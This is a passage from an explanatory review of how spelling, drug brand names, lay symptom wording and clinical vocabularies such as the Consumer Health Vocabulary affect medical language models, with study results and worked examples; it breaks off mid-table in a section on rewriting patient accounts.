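Spelling correction can greatly improve the performance of some software. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) describes a corrector that raised a program's score for finding medical terms in surgical pathology records from 0.60 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Mama and colleagues note that large language models handle errors better than older programs, but *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that these models still lose some accuracy on misspelled text.

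A corrector can also introduce mistakes. "Hypetension" is one letter away from both "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "hypotension" (low blood pressure). If the corrector picks the wrong one, the text passed to the model no longer shows that the original word was ambiguous.

In the MIT experiment, typos also increased wrong advice to stay at home the least, by 1.8 points. Text entirely in lower case increased it by 4.6 points, and software could easily restore the capitals. Colourful language had the largest effect, 5.9 points, through expressions that are correctly spelled and have no medical equivalent.

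Deleting expressions such as "I think" would be risky. A patient who writes "I think I passed out" may be unsure, and the deletion would turn a possibility into a fact. Rewriting the whole message could remove its tone but might lose other information. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, medical students recommended home care much more often after reading summaries of simulated consultations than after reading the original cases.

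### Whether a simpler answer suits the reader

Shorter answers may be a sensible response to simpler questions. Someone who asks about a "shot" may not want an explanation of the immune system, and a long answer could hide the part that matters. MIRA partly allows for this because its scoring counts only lost content and does not penalise plain wording. But Xu and colleagues did not test whether patients understood the fuller answers better or made better decisions with them, and they do not claim that the missing information caused clinical harm.

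Leaving out detail for low-literacy users is easiest to defend when the detail is a mechanism. In one example, GPT-5.4 told a high-literacy user that a fetus clears caffeine slowly because an enzyme has low activity, but left this out for a low-literacy user. Most pregnant women could follow advice about caffeine without knowing about the enzyme. Omitting the glycaemic index cutoff of 55 is harder to justify, because a shopper can check it against a food's listed value and a model can state it in plain words. Someone with little medical knowledge is also less likely to notice that a cutoff is missing or to know what to ask next.

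The argument does not apply to the MIT results. A simpler explanation may suit a particular reader, but how confidently a patient describes a week of painful swallowing does not change whether it needs a doctor's attention.

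## Brand and generic drug names

Synonym mapping should work best when two terms mean exactly the same thing, which is often true of drug names but rarely of symptom phrases. A generic name identifies a drug's active ingredient, and a brand name identifies a company's product. For example, Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, and Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol in Britain). Swapping one name for the other leaves the medical facts in a question unchanged, so if a model does worse after the swap, the change of name must be the cause.

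### Brand names in exam questions

In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a test called RABBITS. They replaced generic names with brand names in questions from MedQA and MedMCQA and compared models' scores before and after.

The researchers struggled to compile a clean list of synonyms even for drug names. They started with RxNorm, the US National Library of Medicine's vocabulary of drug names, which gave 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names. They removed brand names that are also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform", and had a program swap brand and generic names in the questions. Two doctors then found many errors. The program had mixed up combination products and single drugs, inserted veterinary brands, and used the names of skin products for drugs given intravenously. After more filtering,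 a doctor chose one brand for each of 525 generic names. The final test had 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

The table shows the average of the two scores for six of the 23 models.

| Model | Original questions | With brand names | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | −2.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% | −4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 69.7% | −6.9 |
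| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 54.0% | −6.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% | −8.6 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% | +4.1 |

Brand names lowered the scores of 21 of the 23 models, and the average score across all 23 fell by about 4 points. The researchers summarise the drop as 1 to 10%. GPT-4o answered 21 fewer of the 726 questions correctly. The results for closed models need some caution, because GPT-3.5 scored 97% on the original questions, well above the stronger GPT-4o. That may point to a problem in how the test software scored some of these models' answers.

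When the researchers directly tested whether models could match brand names to generic names, the larger models were right more than 97% of the time. These models still answered some questions differently depending on which name was used, so failure to recognise brand names can't explain most of the loss.

### Leaked questions and rare names

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of the questions. They searched Dolma, an open collection of training text with about 3 trillion tokens, for eight-token sequences from the test questions. By this measure, 99.2% of MedQA's test questions and 34.1% of MedMCQA's had leaked into the collection. A model that has memorised a question may do worse when a word in it changes.

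This is good evidence of leakage but weaker evidence that leakage caused the drop in scores. Scores fell more on MedMCQA, which had leaked less. Llama 3 70B, for example, lost 11.5 points on MedMCQA and 2.4 on MedQA. The researchers argue that MedQA scores fell less because more of it had leaked. That would make sense if a model can still recognise a well-memorised question after one word changes. They also tested an OLMo model trained only on Dolma, which lost 3 points on MedMCQA and none on MedQA. But its MedQA score had little room to fall, since it was only 31% and guessing gives 25%.

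Question length could produce the same pattern. Many MedQA questions describe a patient at length, and the other details can point to the answer even if the model gets little information from the drug's name. A short question about a drug's side effects lacks those details. Long questions also contain more eight-token sequences, including stock exam phrases, so the 99.2% may overstate how many questions had leaked in full.

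Brand names are also much rarer in training text. In Dolma, the median generic name appears 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. A model may therefore know which drug a brand name refers to but associate the name less strongly with the drug's side effects, doses and uses.

Medical fine-tuning made the drop larger in the models the researchers checked. Two medically tuned versions of Llama 3 8B scored 80% and 85% on the original questions, but lost 14 and 15 points when brand names replaced generic ones. They still beat the untuned model, but by less, so part of their advantage depended on the exam's wording.

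Perfect synonym mapping would recover the whole loss in this test, because it would restore the original questions. Some of that gain might come from restoring text the model had memorised. A patient's message is new to the model, so mapping could help less there than in the test.

Models can also use brand names more often with one kind of reader than another. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined the mental health treatments that models recommend to different people. Among answers that mentioned sertraline or its brand name, Zoloft, the brand name appeared in 35% of those to patients and 17% of those to clinicians. Changing "Zoloft" to "sertraline" in a patient's message might therefore make it look more like a clinician's and alter the style of the reply. The comparison covered only three drugs and did not vary the name in the question.

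### Tests with smaller effects

Other studies describe models as fairly tolerant of synonyms. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five models on 100 MedMCQA questions in which medical terms had been replaced (for example, "fever" with "pyrexia"). Scores for similarity to the reference answers fell from 94.2 to 90.5 for Llama 3 and from 92.1 to 89.1 for GPT-3.5. Alkaeed concludes that models tend to cope with simple word substitutions but have more trouble when the sentence structure changes.

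Losses of three or four points are about the size of the average drop in RABBITS, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Their measures also differ. RABBITS counted correct answers, whereas a similarity score can stay high when an answer is clinically wrong. Alkaeed acknowledges that such scores may miss a negation that reverses the meaning. The substitutions were also not always synonyms; one example replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

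RAmBLA, a 2024 study that Alkaeed cites, found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were nearly as accurate when single words were misspelled or replaced with synonyms. Irrelevant sentences had a larger effect on two smaller models, lowering their performance by 20% and 38%. Common medical synonyms appear often in training text, which could explain why they cause fewer problems than an obscure brand name.

In *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested drug synonyms more directly. They trained a small Llama model to predict whether two drugs interact, then replaced both drug names in 556 pairs with synonyms from the DrugBank database. The synonyms were chemical or other alternative names rather than brand names.

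| Information given to the model | Same prediction after the swap | Score with usual names | Score with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 73% | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Names and facts about each drug | 85% | 0.771 | 0.753 |

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model depended less on a drug's name when the prompt included facts about the drug, such as the enzymes that process it and the proteins it acts on. But the researchers took these facts from each drug's database entry and left them unchanged when they swapped the names. A real system would first have to link the unfamiliar name to the right entry through synonym mapping.

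### Guessing a drug's class from its ending

Generic names can also mislead, because a model can use a name's ending to give a plausible answer about a drug it has learned little about. The World Health Organization standardises many of these endings to show a drug's class. Names ending in "-olol", such as atenolol, usually belong to beta blockers, which slow the heart.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, first tested models with invented drugs such as "dimicillin", which the models often treated as a real antibiotic because of its ending. In multiple-choice questions, larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B made this inference more often than models with 7 billion parameters. Telling models to reason step by step reduced the error, but they then rejected slightly more real drugs.

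The researchers next measured how far models relied on the endings of 653 real drug names. They replaced the beginning of each name, the ending or both with invented syllables, and recorded the probability of the expected answer each time. The contribution of the ending is:

ending score = (p(real ending only) − p(neither part real)) / (p(full name) − p(neither part real))

In an invented example, the probability is 0.90 with the full name "atenolol", 0.75 with only the real ending, 0.25 with only the real beginning and 0.20 with neither. The ending score is 0.55 / 0.70 = 0.79. The beginning contributes 0.05 / 0.70 = 0.07, and the remaining 0.14 comes from recognising the whole name. The model has mostly identified a beta blocker, and there is little sign that it uses information specific to atenolol.

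The researchers applied this method to Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The two tasks were to define the drug and to judge whether it was suitable for a condition.

| Main influence on the answer | Definition | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable difference from an invented name | 384 drugs (59%) | 334 (51%) |
| Ending | 120 (18%) | 80 (12%) |
| Whole name | 115 (18%) | 172 (26%) |
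| Beginning, or a mixture | 34 (5%) | 67 (10%) |

Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) interprets the top row as showing little sign of drug-specific knowledge. That is reasonable for Olmo, but the measure can't always distinguish a lack of knowledge from a tendency to answer yes. Meditron, a medical model, showed no reliable difference for 474 drugs in the suitability task, mainly because it accepted almost any name as a real drug.

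In a sample of 70 drugs for which the ending had the most influence, Olmo chose the expected definition 56 times, but only three of those 56 explanations mentioned the ending. Ai2 reports that Olmo relied more on endings for drugs that were rarer in its training text, though the correlation was weak in the definition task (−0.21) and not significant in the suitability task.

Drugs whose names have the same ending can work differently. Mo and colleagues found that Olmo confused antazoline with naphazoline and described the wrong mechanism. Antazoline is an antihistamine, while naphazoline narrows blood vessels to relieve redness or congestion.

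This shortcut may also explain part of the RABBITS result. The name "atenolol" indicates the drug's class, but the brand name, Tenormin, does not. Replacing generic names with brand names would remove this clue, even for a model that could match the two names when asked. Mapping Tenormin to atenolol would restore the clue without adding any knowledge of the drug itself.

### Chinese medicines and misleading names

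Names can mislead models more seriously when they have no systematic link to the ingredients. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight general and specialised models could list the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines. Models often took names like New Snow Tablets literally, although those tablets contain no snow. When a name did include a real ingredient, as in Compound Danshen Tablets, GPT-3.5 tended to list only that herb.

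The models also listed common ingredients too often. Licorice is in 55 of the 220 medicines, but one specialised model listed it for 153. This resembles over-focus on a common disease. A synonym table could not correct either error, because the researchers had already used the official names.

A model checked a medicine's ingredients more accurately when it was given reference text. Researchers asked models whether a list of ingredients matched a medicine, after replacing half the ingredients in half of the lists. Accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. When they gave a general Llama 3 model the ten most relevant entries from China's official pharmacopoeia, accuracy rose to 82%. The questions came from the same book, so the test favoured look-up. All of the models were small or old by late 2026.

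### A message passed through a synonym table

A patient might write, "I'm on Flomax and Bactrim. I nearly fainted when I stood up today." A synonym table would need to handle three words in this message.

| Word | Possible entry | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flomax | Tamsulosin in the United States, morniflumate in Italy | The table uses the wrong country's entry |
| Bactrim | Trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole | The table keeps only one ingredient |
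| today | The ingredient of a product called Today | The table replaces an ordinary word |

For an American patient, replacing "Flomax" with "tamsulosin" is helpful. Tamsulosin treats the symptoms of an enlarged prostate and can lower blood pressure when someone stands up, so it could explain the near-faint. But Italian pharmacies have sold morniflumate, an anti-inflammatory drug, as Flomax. If the patient bought Flomax in Italy and the software used an American table, the model would attribute the near-faint to a drug the patient had never taken.

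The error with Bactrim could be just as serious, because if the table returned only trimethoprim, the model might not warn a patient who is allergic to sulfamethoxazole. The doctors who checked RABBITS found this kind of mistake in their own data.

Restricting the table to one field of medicine removes some ambiguity. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) describes a system that prompts a language model to list brand names for each generic drug. The prompt specifies drugs for nervous system illnesses, to avoid identical names from other drug classes. This restriction wouldn't suit a general health chatbot, whose users may take several unrelated medicines. A safer normaliser would check where the patient bought the drug, keep the original name beside the replacement, and ask the patient which drug they mean when more than one entry fits.

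### Safety facts missing from the text

Even with the right generic name, a model also needs information about who should avoid the drug. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, checked how often ordinary reference text contains this information. For each of 574 drugs, they selected three conditions that the drug treats and three contraindications (conditions that make the drug unsafe to take). Wikipedia and a set of research abstracts together named 29.0% of the treated conditions but only 15.9% of the contraindications.

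Different names for the same disease explain very little of this gap. In a separate sample of 600 contraindications, Wikipedia used the disease's exact name for 5.5%. Also counting alternative names, such as "juvenile diabetes" for type 1 diabetes, raised this to 6.7%. Accepting the name of a broader group of diseases added less than two percentage points after correction for chance matches. A table of drug names would not narrow the gap either, because the researchers were already reading each drug's own article.

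Some of the missing facts may be present in less detail. For example, an article might mention only myasthenia gravis where the database lists adult-onset myasthenia gravis. Still, in a slightly smaller sample, 22.9% of the contraindications appeared in official US drug labels, about the same share as for treated conditions (23.7%). Most of those contraindications were in the warnings and other parts of the label, and only 2.6% of all contraindications in the sample appeared in the section headed "Contraindications".

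Rayeed and colleagues then gave three open models an extract from the label instead of one from Wikipedia or the abstracts. Accuracy on contraindications rose from 40.0% to 55.8% when the label named the condition, but fell by 4.9 points when it did not. The weighted gain across all 346 questions was only about 3 points, so a system should check that the label names the condition before relying on it.

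Finding the right label also depends on the drug's name. A search for tretinoin, a skin treatment, can return the label of a product that also contains the antibiotic clindamycin, with warnings about bowel inflammation that apply only to the antibiotic. If a synonym table had replaced the Italian patient's "Flomax" with "tamsulosin", the system would have retrieved accurate safety information about the wrong drug.

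## Mapping lay terms to medical concepts

Official product lists can supply synonyms for drugs, but there is no official list of everyday names for symptoms, so someone has to collect the words patients use and decide what each one means in medical terms. The Consumer Health Vocabulary is the best-known open attempt to do this in English. It links lay terms to UMLS concepts, and researchers still use it in 2026, although its last update was in 2011.

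### How researchers collected the terms

*Development of a Consumer Health Vocabulary by Mining Health Forum Texts* describes two earlier vocabularies, from 1998 and 2001, whose makers matched lay and medical terms by hand. Zeng and Tse (2006), in *Exploring and Developing Consumer Health Vocabularies*, proposed starting from real searches instead. Their data were more than 12 million queries that people typed into MedlinePlus, a health website for the public, between October 2002 and September 2003. A few phrases appeared very often. "Kidney stones", for example, made up over 95% of the expressions likely to mean kidney calculi. Zeng and Tse took this as evidence that lay language is consistent enough to list, at least among people who use such websites.

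Zeng, Tse and colleagues (2007), in *Term Identification Methods for Consumer Health Vocabulary Development*, and Keselman, Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Consumer Health Concepts That Do Not Map to the UMLS*, describe the work that followed:

1. Software matched as many queries as it could to names in the UMLS.
2. It broke the remaining queries into short strings of words and counted them.
3. Six researchers voted on whether each frequent string was a health term. They accepted "bypass surgery" but not "fever in".
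4. Reviewers linked each accepted term to a UMLS concept, or created a new concept if none fitted.

The six researchers reached a decision on 1,893 strings and accepted 753. The strings came from the public, but no lay people helped judge what they meant. The researchers also had little context, because a search query is usually only a few words long.

Keselman and colleagues examined 1,046 terms that software had failed to match, including 293 they had added from messages on more than 25 online health forums. Reviewers linked all but 64 to existing concepts. Only 17 of the 64 expressed an idea with no professional counterpart, such as "eye genes". Eleven of those 17 came from the forums, although the forums had supplied fewer than a third of all the terms. The researchers suggest that people imitate medical language when they search and write more freely to their peers. A vocabulary built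 mainly from searches may therefore cover long, chatty messages less well than short queries.

A lay term can relate to the UMLS in four ways, according to Keselman and colleagues.

| Relationship | Lay term | UMLS concept |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, same meaning | "pain" | Pain |
| Different word, same meaning | "nosebleed" | Epistaxis |
| Same word, different meaning | "leg" (the whole limb) | Leg (knee to ankle only) |
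| No equivalent | "eye genes" | None; the nearest are two genes for eye colour |

Words whose lay and medical meanings differ are the hardest for software to catch, because they still match a medical term exactly. Zeng and Tse give the example of "depression", which a patient may use for ordinary sadness. Similarly, doctors use "anorexia" for loss of appetite, while most other people mean the eating disorder. Keselman and colleagues did not count these cases, which are difficult to study, but thought they might be common.

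### Gaps and trivial variants

By 2011 the vocabulary had 152,778 entries for 58,319 concepts (Doing-Harris and Zeng-Treitler, 2011, *Computer-Assisted Update of a Consumer Health Vocabulary Through Mining of Social Network*). George Washington University's *CHV Files* shows that the vocabulary's makers also scored how familiar each term is to the public and kept a list of known wrong links. They included misspellings, such as "Chron's disease" for Crohn's disease, and flagged them as "disparaged". But the National Library of Medicine leaves flagged terms out of the UMLS edition, so a developer who uses that edition loses some of the spellings that patients type.

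Doing-Harris and Zeng-Treitler tried to automate the updates. In 300 pages from PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients compare experiences, they found 651 valid terms missing from both the vocabulary and the UMLS. Their software then discarded phrases that did not appear in a set of 70,000 medical records, a filter that tends to reject words only patients use. This removed most of the irrelevant text but also 436 of the 651 valid terms, including "brain fog".

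Ibrahim, Gauch and colleagues (2020), in *Enriching Consumer Health Vocabulary Using Enhanced GloVe Word Embedding*, found that many of the vocabulary's supposed lay terms were still jargon. For about 27,000 of the 56,000 UMLS concepts it covers (48%), the lay terms differed from the professional term only in capital letters, plurals, numbers or punctuation. Their follow-up, *An Automated Method To Enrich Consumer Health Vocabularies Using GloVe Word Embeddings* (2021), gives the entries for headache as an example: "headache", "headaches", "head ache" and "ache head".

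The 48% figure makes the vocabulary look somewhat worse than it is. Patients do say "headache", and there may be no plainer word to add. Plurals also help software that needs an exact match. But the finding means the vocabulary offers distinct lay wording for at most about 29,000 of its 56,000 concepts.

Some recent projects use the vocabulary in the opposite direction, to make medical text easier to read. *Towards more patient friendly clinical notes through language models and ontologies* (Moramarco, Juric and colleagues, 2021) used it to replace terms such as "otalgia" with "earache". *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026) used it to help a language model write lay captions for medical images. The vocabulary's entry for "lesion" was just "lesions", so the model supplied "growth" or "abnormal area" in 98% of cases. No consumer vocabulary had a term for 404 of the project's concepts (16.8%), mostly small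 anatomical structures and technical descriptions of scans. Few patients would mention these, so the gap matters less for reading patients' messages than for explaining results to them.

### Lookup, embeddings and retrieval

Dictionary lookup is the simplest way to use such a list. The software converts the message to lower case, searches it for phrases on the list and returns the concept code for each match. This is fast, and anyone can check why it returned a code. But it misses any phrase not on the list, and it does not determine which meaning a word has in a particular message.

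Embeddings avoid the need for an exact match. They are vectors like those inside a language model, but each one represents a whole phrase. Training determines which phrases get similar vectors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained embeddings on posts from a health forum, so words that appear in the same contexts are close together. The nearest word to "bowel" was "bladder", and the nearest to "skin" was "itch". These words are related but not synonyms, so a normaliser that swapped them would add symptoms the patient had not reported.

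SapBERT, which Fangyu Liu and colleagues published in 2021, learns from synonyms instead. It starts from a language model for biomedical text and continues training on millions of pairs of UMLS names. Training moves two names closer together if they share a concept code and further apart if they do not. Azam, Jiang and Bernard (2026), in *Normalizing Health Concepts with Biomedical Embedding and LLMs*, used SapBERT to turn 3,594,105 English UMLS terms into lists of 768 numbers each. To map a new phrase, they computed its list q and compared it with the list h for every term:

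similarity(q, h) = q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + … + q₇₆₈h₇₆₈

Every list of numbers was first scaled to a vector length of 1, so identical phrases score 1. The software returns the code of the highest-scoring term. In an invented example with two numbers per list instead of 768, a patient's phrase is (0.6, 0.8), "hyperglycaemia" is (0.8, 0.6) and "dietary sugar" is (1, 0). The phrase scores 0.96 with "hyperglycaemia" and 0.60 with "dietary sugar", so the software returns the code for hyperglycaemia.

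This search picks the nearest of 3.59 million terms even when a patient's phrase has no medical meaning, unless the software's developers set a minimum score.

The third method adds a language model. An embedding search retrieves a short list of candidate concepts, and the model then chooses one. If the prompt includes the rest of the message, the model can also use that context.

The table shows what each method would probably do with two everyday complaints. It is an illustration, not a test result.

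| Method | "My sugar is high" | "I feel dizzy" |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Glucose or diabetes, depending on the table, with "high" as a separate word | Dizziness |
| Embedding search | Hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar), because the search compares the whole phrase | Dizziness, with vertigo and faintness close behind |
| Language model with candidates | Hyperglycaemia, and the rest of the message can confirm it | Vertigo if the patient adds that the room spins; faintness if it happens on standing |

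"Sugar" is hard to map with a lookup table because the table's developers give the word two meanings in their own papers. Zeng and Tse list it as a colloquial word for diabetes, while Keselman and colleagues pair it with glucose. If the table holds only the first meaning, a patient who reports one high reading appears to have a chronic disease. The medical language model would then have good reason to focus on diabetes, because the normaliser gave it the wrong input. Mama and colleagues report that larger models already understand "sugar is high", so mapping it could do harm with little benefit.

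"Dizzy" can mean a spinning sensation, which often points to the inner ear, or near-fainting, which often points to blood pressure or the heart. No method can determine which one the patient means from the word alone. If the message gives no further detail, the safest output is the general term "dizziness" and a question to the patient. A system that has to pick the most specific candidate would be guessing, and the medical language model would receive the guess as if the patient had said it.

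### Accuracy of the three methods

*Generalizable Approaches for Medical Term Normalization* (Berkowitz, Fatapour and Tatonetti, 2024) compares four ways of using GPT-4 and embeddings to link synonyms of medical terms to entries in SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for health records. The comparison used one set of 106 cancer terms and another of 750 terms from a hospital's billing codes.

| Method | 106 cancer terms | 750 mixed terms |
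|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 from memory | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4 with the full list of terms in the prompt | 86.4% | 40.8% |
| Embedding search alone | 86.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4 choosing among retrieved candidates | 89.8% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 could recall only a few common entries, such as the one for breast cancer in women. Giving it the full list worked well only when the list was short, and the researchers think the irrelevant terms in a long list overwhelmed the model. The best method got most of its accuracy from the search, since adding GPT-4 raised the score by only 3.8 points on each set.

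These results are weak evidence about patients' language, because GPT-4 itself wrote the synonyms. GPT-4 is also an old model by late 2026, and newer ones may recall more codes. Looking codes up would still be useful if a model recalled them well, because a developer can check a looked-up code against its source. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (Ahn, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the language model uses software tools to consult concept tables instead of recalling codes.

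Azam and colleagues used real phrases from hospital records and Twitter. The clinical set had 3,144 expressions for COVID-19 signs and symptoms from three hospitals. The Twitter set had 102 phrases from people describing fever or difficulty breathing, such as "breathing has become a full-time job". For the tweets, a language model first suggested a standard medical term, and SapBERT then found the code for that term. The retrieval method reverses this order and searches first.

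| Method | Clinical phrases | Twitter phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup | 68% | 24% |
| MetaMap Lite | 58% | 12% |
| SapBERT | 86% | Not reported |
| Language model, then SapBERT | Not reported | 88% to 98% |

MetaMap Lite, a dictionary-based program from the National Library of Medicine, did worse than plain lookup because it often matched only part of a phrase. For example, it mapped "ache in joint" to the general concept "ache" instead of joint pain.

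SapBERT's 86% includes many phrases that are already UMLS names. An exact match gets the highest possible similarity, so SapBERT should have correctly mapped nearly all of the 68% that lookup got right. The other 18 percentage points would then be about 56% of the phrases that lookup did not map correctly. This 56% is a better estimate of SapBERT's accuracy on new wording, though the phrases came from health workers, not patients.

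The high Twitter scores came from a test that was easy in one respect. The correct answer was always one of two symptoms, and a program that always answered "fever" would have scored 53%. The researchers had removed a third group of phrases, about loss of taste or smell, because these could need two codes. The seven language models differed by no more than ten phrases, so the ranking from GPT-4o mini (98%) down to Gemini 2.5 Flash (88%) means little. The test does show that language models recognise colourful descriptions of two common symptoms far better than a dictionary does.

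Software reading real messages must also find the relevant phrases, whereas Azam and colleagues supplied them. If each message mentions five symptoms and the software maps each symptom correctly 86% of the time, it gets all five right in 0.86⁵ = 47% of messages. At 98% per symptom, it gets all five right in 90%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is only roughly true because a patient who uses one unusual expression is likely to use others.

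Dictionary lookup can also fail on clinicians' notes. *Automatic genetic phenotype normalization from dysmorphology physical examinations* (Weissenbacher, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to code doctors' descriptions of children with possible genetic conditions. In the test set, 55% of the abnormal findings matched no name or synonym in the Human Phenotype Ontology. The best system, which used a language model, scored 0.82 out of 1. Pairs of human coders agreed at 0.84, so this measure left little room for improvement.

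There is less work on languages other than English. Patzelt (2024), in *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting*, linked posts from a German health forum to UMLS concepts. A multilingual version of SapBERT did better than methods that compare spelling. Adding the surrounding text made the results worse, although Patzelt had expected it to help with lay phrases. A language model that reads the whole message might use context better, but this needs testing.

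### How clinicians edit AI-drafted notes

Clinicians routinely turn everyday language into medical records, and their edits show how much of that work is replacing words. Ambient AI listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 71,173 note sections from 34,726 visits at the University of California, Irvine.

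A dictionary of 71,386 lay-to-clinical pairs combined the Consumer Health Vocabulary with newer plain-language lists. A program counted a replacement when a lay term disappeared from a section and its paired clinical term appeared there for the first time. It found 7,576 replacements, in 5.8% of sections.

| Lay term in the draft | Clinical term in the final note | Sections |
|---|---|---|
| therapy | treatment | 99 |
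| medication | drug | 96 |
| doctor | clinician | 58 |
| degenerative arthritis | osteoarthritis | 20 |
| sugar | glucose | 19 |
| high blood pressure | hypertension | 10 |

The most frequent pairs were hardly translations from lay to medical language. For example, "medication" is at least as clinical as "drug". Replacements that made a diagnosis or measurement more precise were much rarer.

Cho and colleagues report that replacements made up about 1.2% of all deletions of lay terms, but the deletions they list by section total about 1.02 million, which would make the share 0.7%. By either figure, clinicians rarely replaced one term with another. They mostly shortened the text, and clinical terms fell by 29%, about as much as lay terms (28%).

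The method misses some replacements, such as a change from "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" when the draft already contained "hypertension" elsewhere in the section. The AI may also have translated many of the patient's words before the clinician saw the draft. Clinicians edit notes for other clinicians, so their habits don't show what input would help a language model. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that a table of word pairs could reproduce what a clinician does with a patient's account, because much of that work is deciding what to leave out and how to organise the rest.

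### Severity, doubt and idioms

A concept code identifies a symptom but usually doesn't record how bad it is, how long it has lasted or how sure the patient is. The examples below come from the tweets in Azam and colleagues' study, Ibrahim and colleagues' 2021 paper, and Patzelt's thesis.

| Patient's phrase | Concept | What the concept omits |
|---|---|---|
| "breathing has become a full-time job" | Dyspnoea (breathlessness) | That it is severe and constant |
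| "temperature is still crazy at 39.4" | Fever | The reading, and that it has lasted |
| "temp between 37.3–37.8" | Fever | That it is mild |
| "head spinning a little" | Dizziness | The spinning, which suggests vertigo, and that it is slight |
| "sweating to death at night" (translated from German) | Sleep hyperhidrosis (heavy sweating during sleep) | How the patient experiences it |

Mapping can also make a symptom sound worse. Many doctors define a fever as 38°C or more, so a temperature between 37.3°C and 37.8°C would not qualify. One language model answered "subfebrile", meaning slightly raised, which describes the reading better than "fever" does. The scoring counted this as an error because the expected code was for fever. For "temp that won't come down", a model suggested "refractory fever", which preserves the detail that the fever has persisted. This was also marked wrong, so a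 system can get a higher accuracy score by discarding detail.

Mapping a patient's words to a medical code can also lose the patient's doubt and the timing of a symptom. "I think I had a temperature last week" and "I have a temperature of 40" both map to the same code for fever. Software can store certainty and timing in separate fields, but only if its developers provide them. It also needs a field for denied symptoms, because the code alone doesn't show that the patient denied them.

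Idioms often have several possible medical equivalents. Patzelt points out that heavy sweating at night could come from hot weather, a cold or another disease, and that a coder has to decide whether to record the sweating, its timing or both together. "Sleep hyperhidrosis" is a reasonable choice, but it suggests an established disorder when the patient may only have slept in a warm room.

Even a correct code can leave out something a doctor would want to know. Zeng and Tse retell the case of a woman in hospital with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), whose father and husband were plumbers. Her medical team had told her that she had "water in the lungs", and she was trying to get it out by making herself vomit and urinating frequently in bed. If she had typed "I have water in my lungs" to a chatbot, a normaliser could have produced the right concept and still removed the phrase that explained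 her behaviour.

Keeping the patient's text beside the codes would prevent most of these losses, since the medical language model could use both. The model might still give more weight to a definite code than to a vague sentence, so a wrong code could still do harm.

### Correct codes and correct diagnoses

These mapping studies measured whether the software chose the expected code or, in Cho and colleagues' study, how often clinicians changed a term. None of them gave the mapped text to a medical language model and counted its correct diagnoses.

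Some evidence comes from other tasks. *Consumers' Use of UMLS Concepts on Social Media* cites an experiment in which Plovnick and Zeng reworded patients' health searches in professional terms, and about 40% of the reworded searches gave better results. Search engines then relied heavily on matching words, so a modern language model might benefit less. Shefchek and colleagues did test diagnosis, using Exomiser, and found only a small loss with lay terms. But the researchers chose those terms from a list, so no software had to interpret a patient's own words.

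To test mapping directly, researchers would give the same model the same patients' messages with and without mapping, and compare its diagnoses. Mapping accuracy is a poor substitute because it counts every error equally, although some errors matter much more than others. If the software maps "affecting my breathing" to respiratory distress instead of breathlessness, the list of likely diseases may hardly change. If it maps "my sugar is high" to diabetes, it adds a diagnosis that the patient never reported.

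## Rewriting the patient's account before diagnosis

In *Same Facts, Different Diagnosis*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) tested whether models answer medical questions more accurately after rewriting the patient's whole account in clinical prose. The first version of their paper covered seven models, and a later version, *Same Illness, Different Voice*, covered 12.

### One case in three voices

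The team selected 1,000 MedQA questions that describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or a test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then retold each case in three voices. The clinical voice is third-person medical prose, much like the original. In the socioeconomic voice, patients describe their illness in everyday words and mention worries about money or work. In the cultural voice, they use metaphors and talk about topics such as duty and family. The team told the model not to mention race, income or cultural identity explicitly, so that only the way the patient tells the story would vary.

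The team used a separate model call to check that each retelling kept the medical facts. This model was not given the instructions used to write the retelling. It listed every clinical fact in the original question and looked for each one in the retelling, whether in medical, everyday or metaphorical language. If a retelling failed, the generator tried again, up to ten times. All 3,000 released retellings had passed this check. Three people with clinical training then read the retellings of 100 cases and judged that every one preserved the facts.

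The audit was less strict than this suggests. The original questions always give the patient's age, but at least a third of the patient-voice accounts seem to have passed without stating it as a number. The audit also checked only for missing facts, so an account that added new ones could still pass.

### The shopkeeper with dementia

In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has been irritable and forgetful for eight months. He insults customers, can't manage his money, struggles to find words and has accused someone of using black magic on his shop. He has no hallucinations. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia, which often begins with changes in behaviour or language. Another option is Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

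| Voice | Denial of hallucinations | Models choosing Pick's disease | Models choosing Lewy body dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
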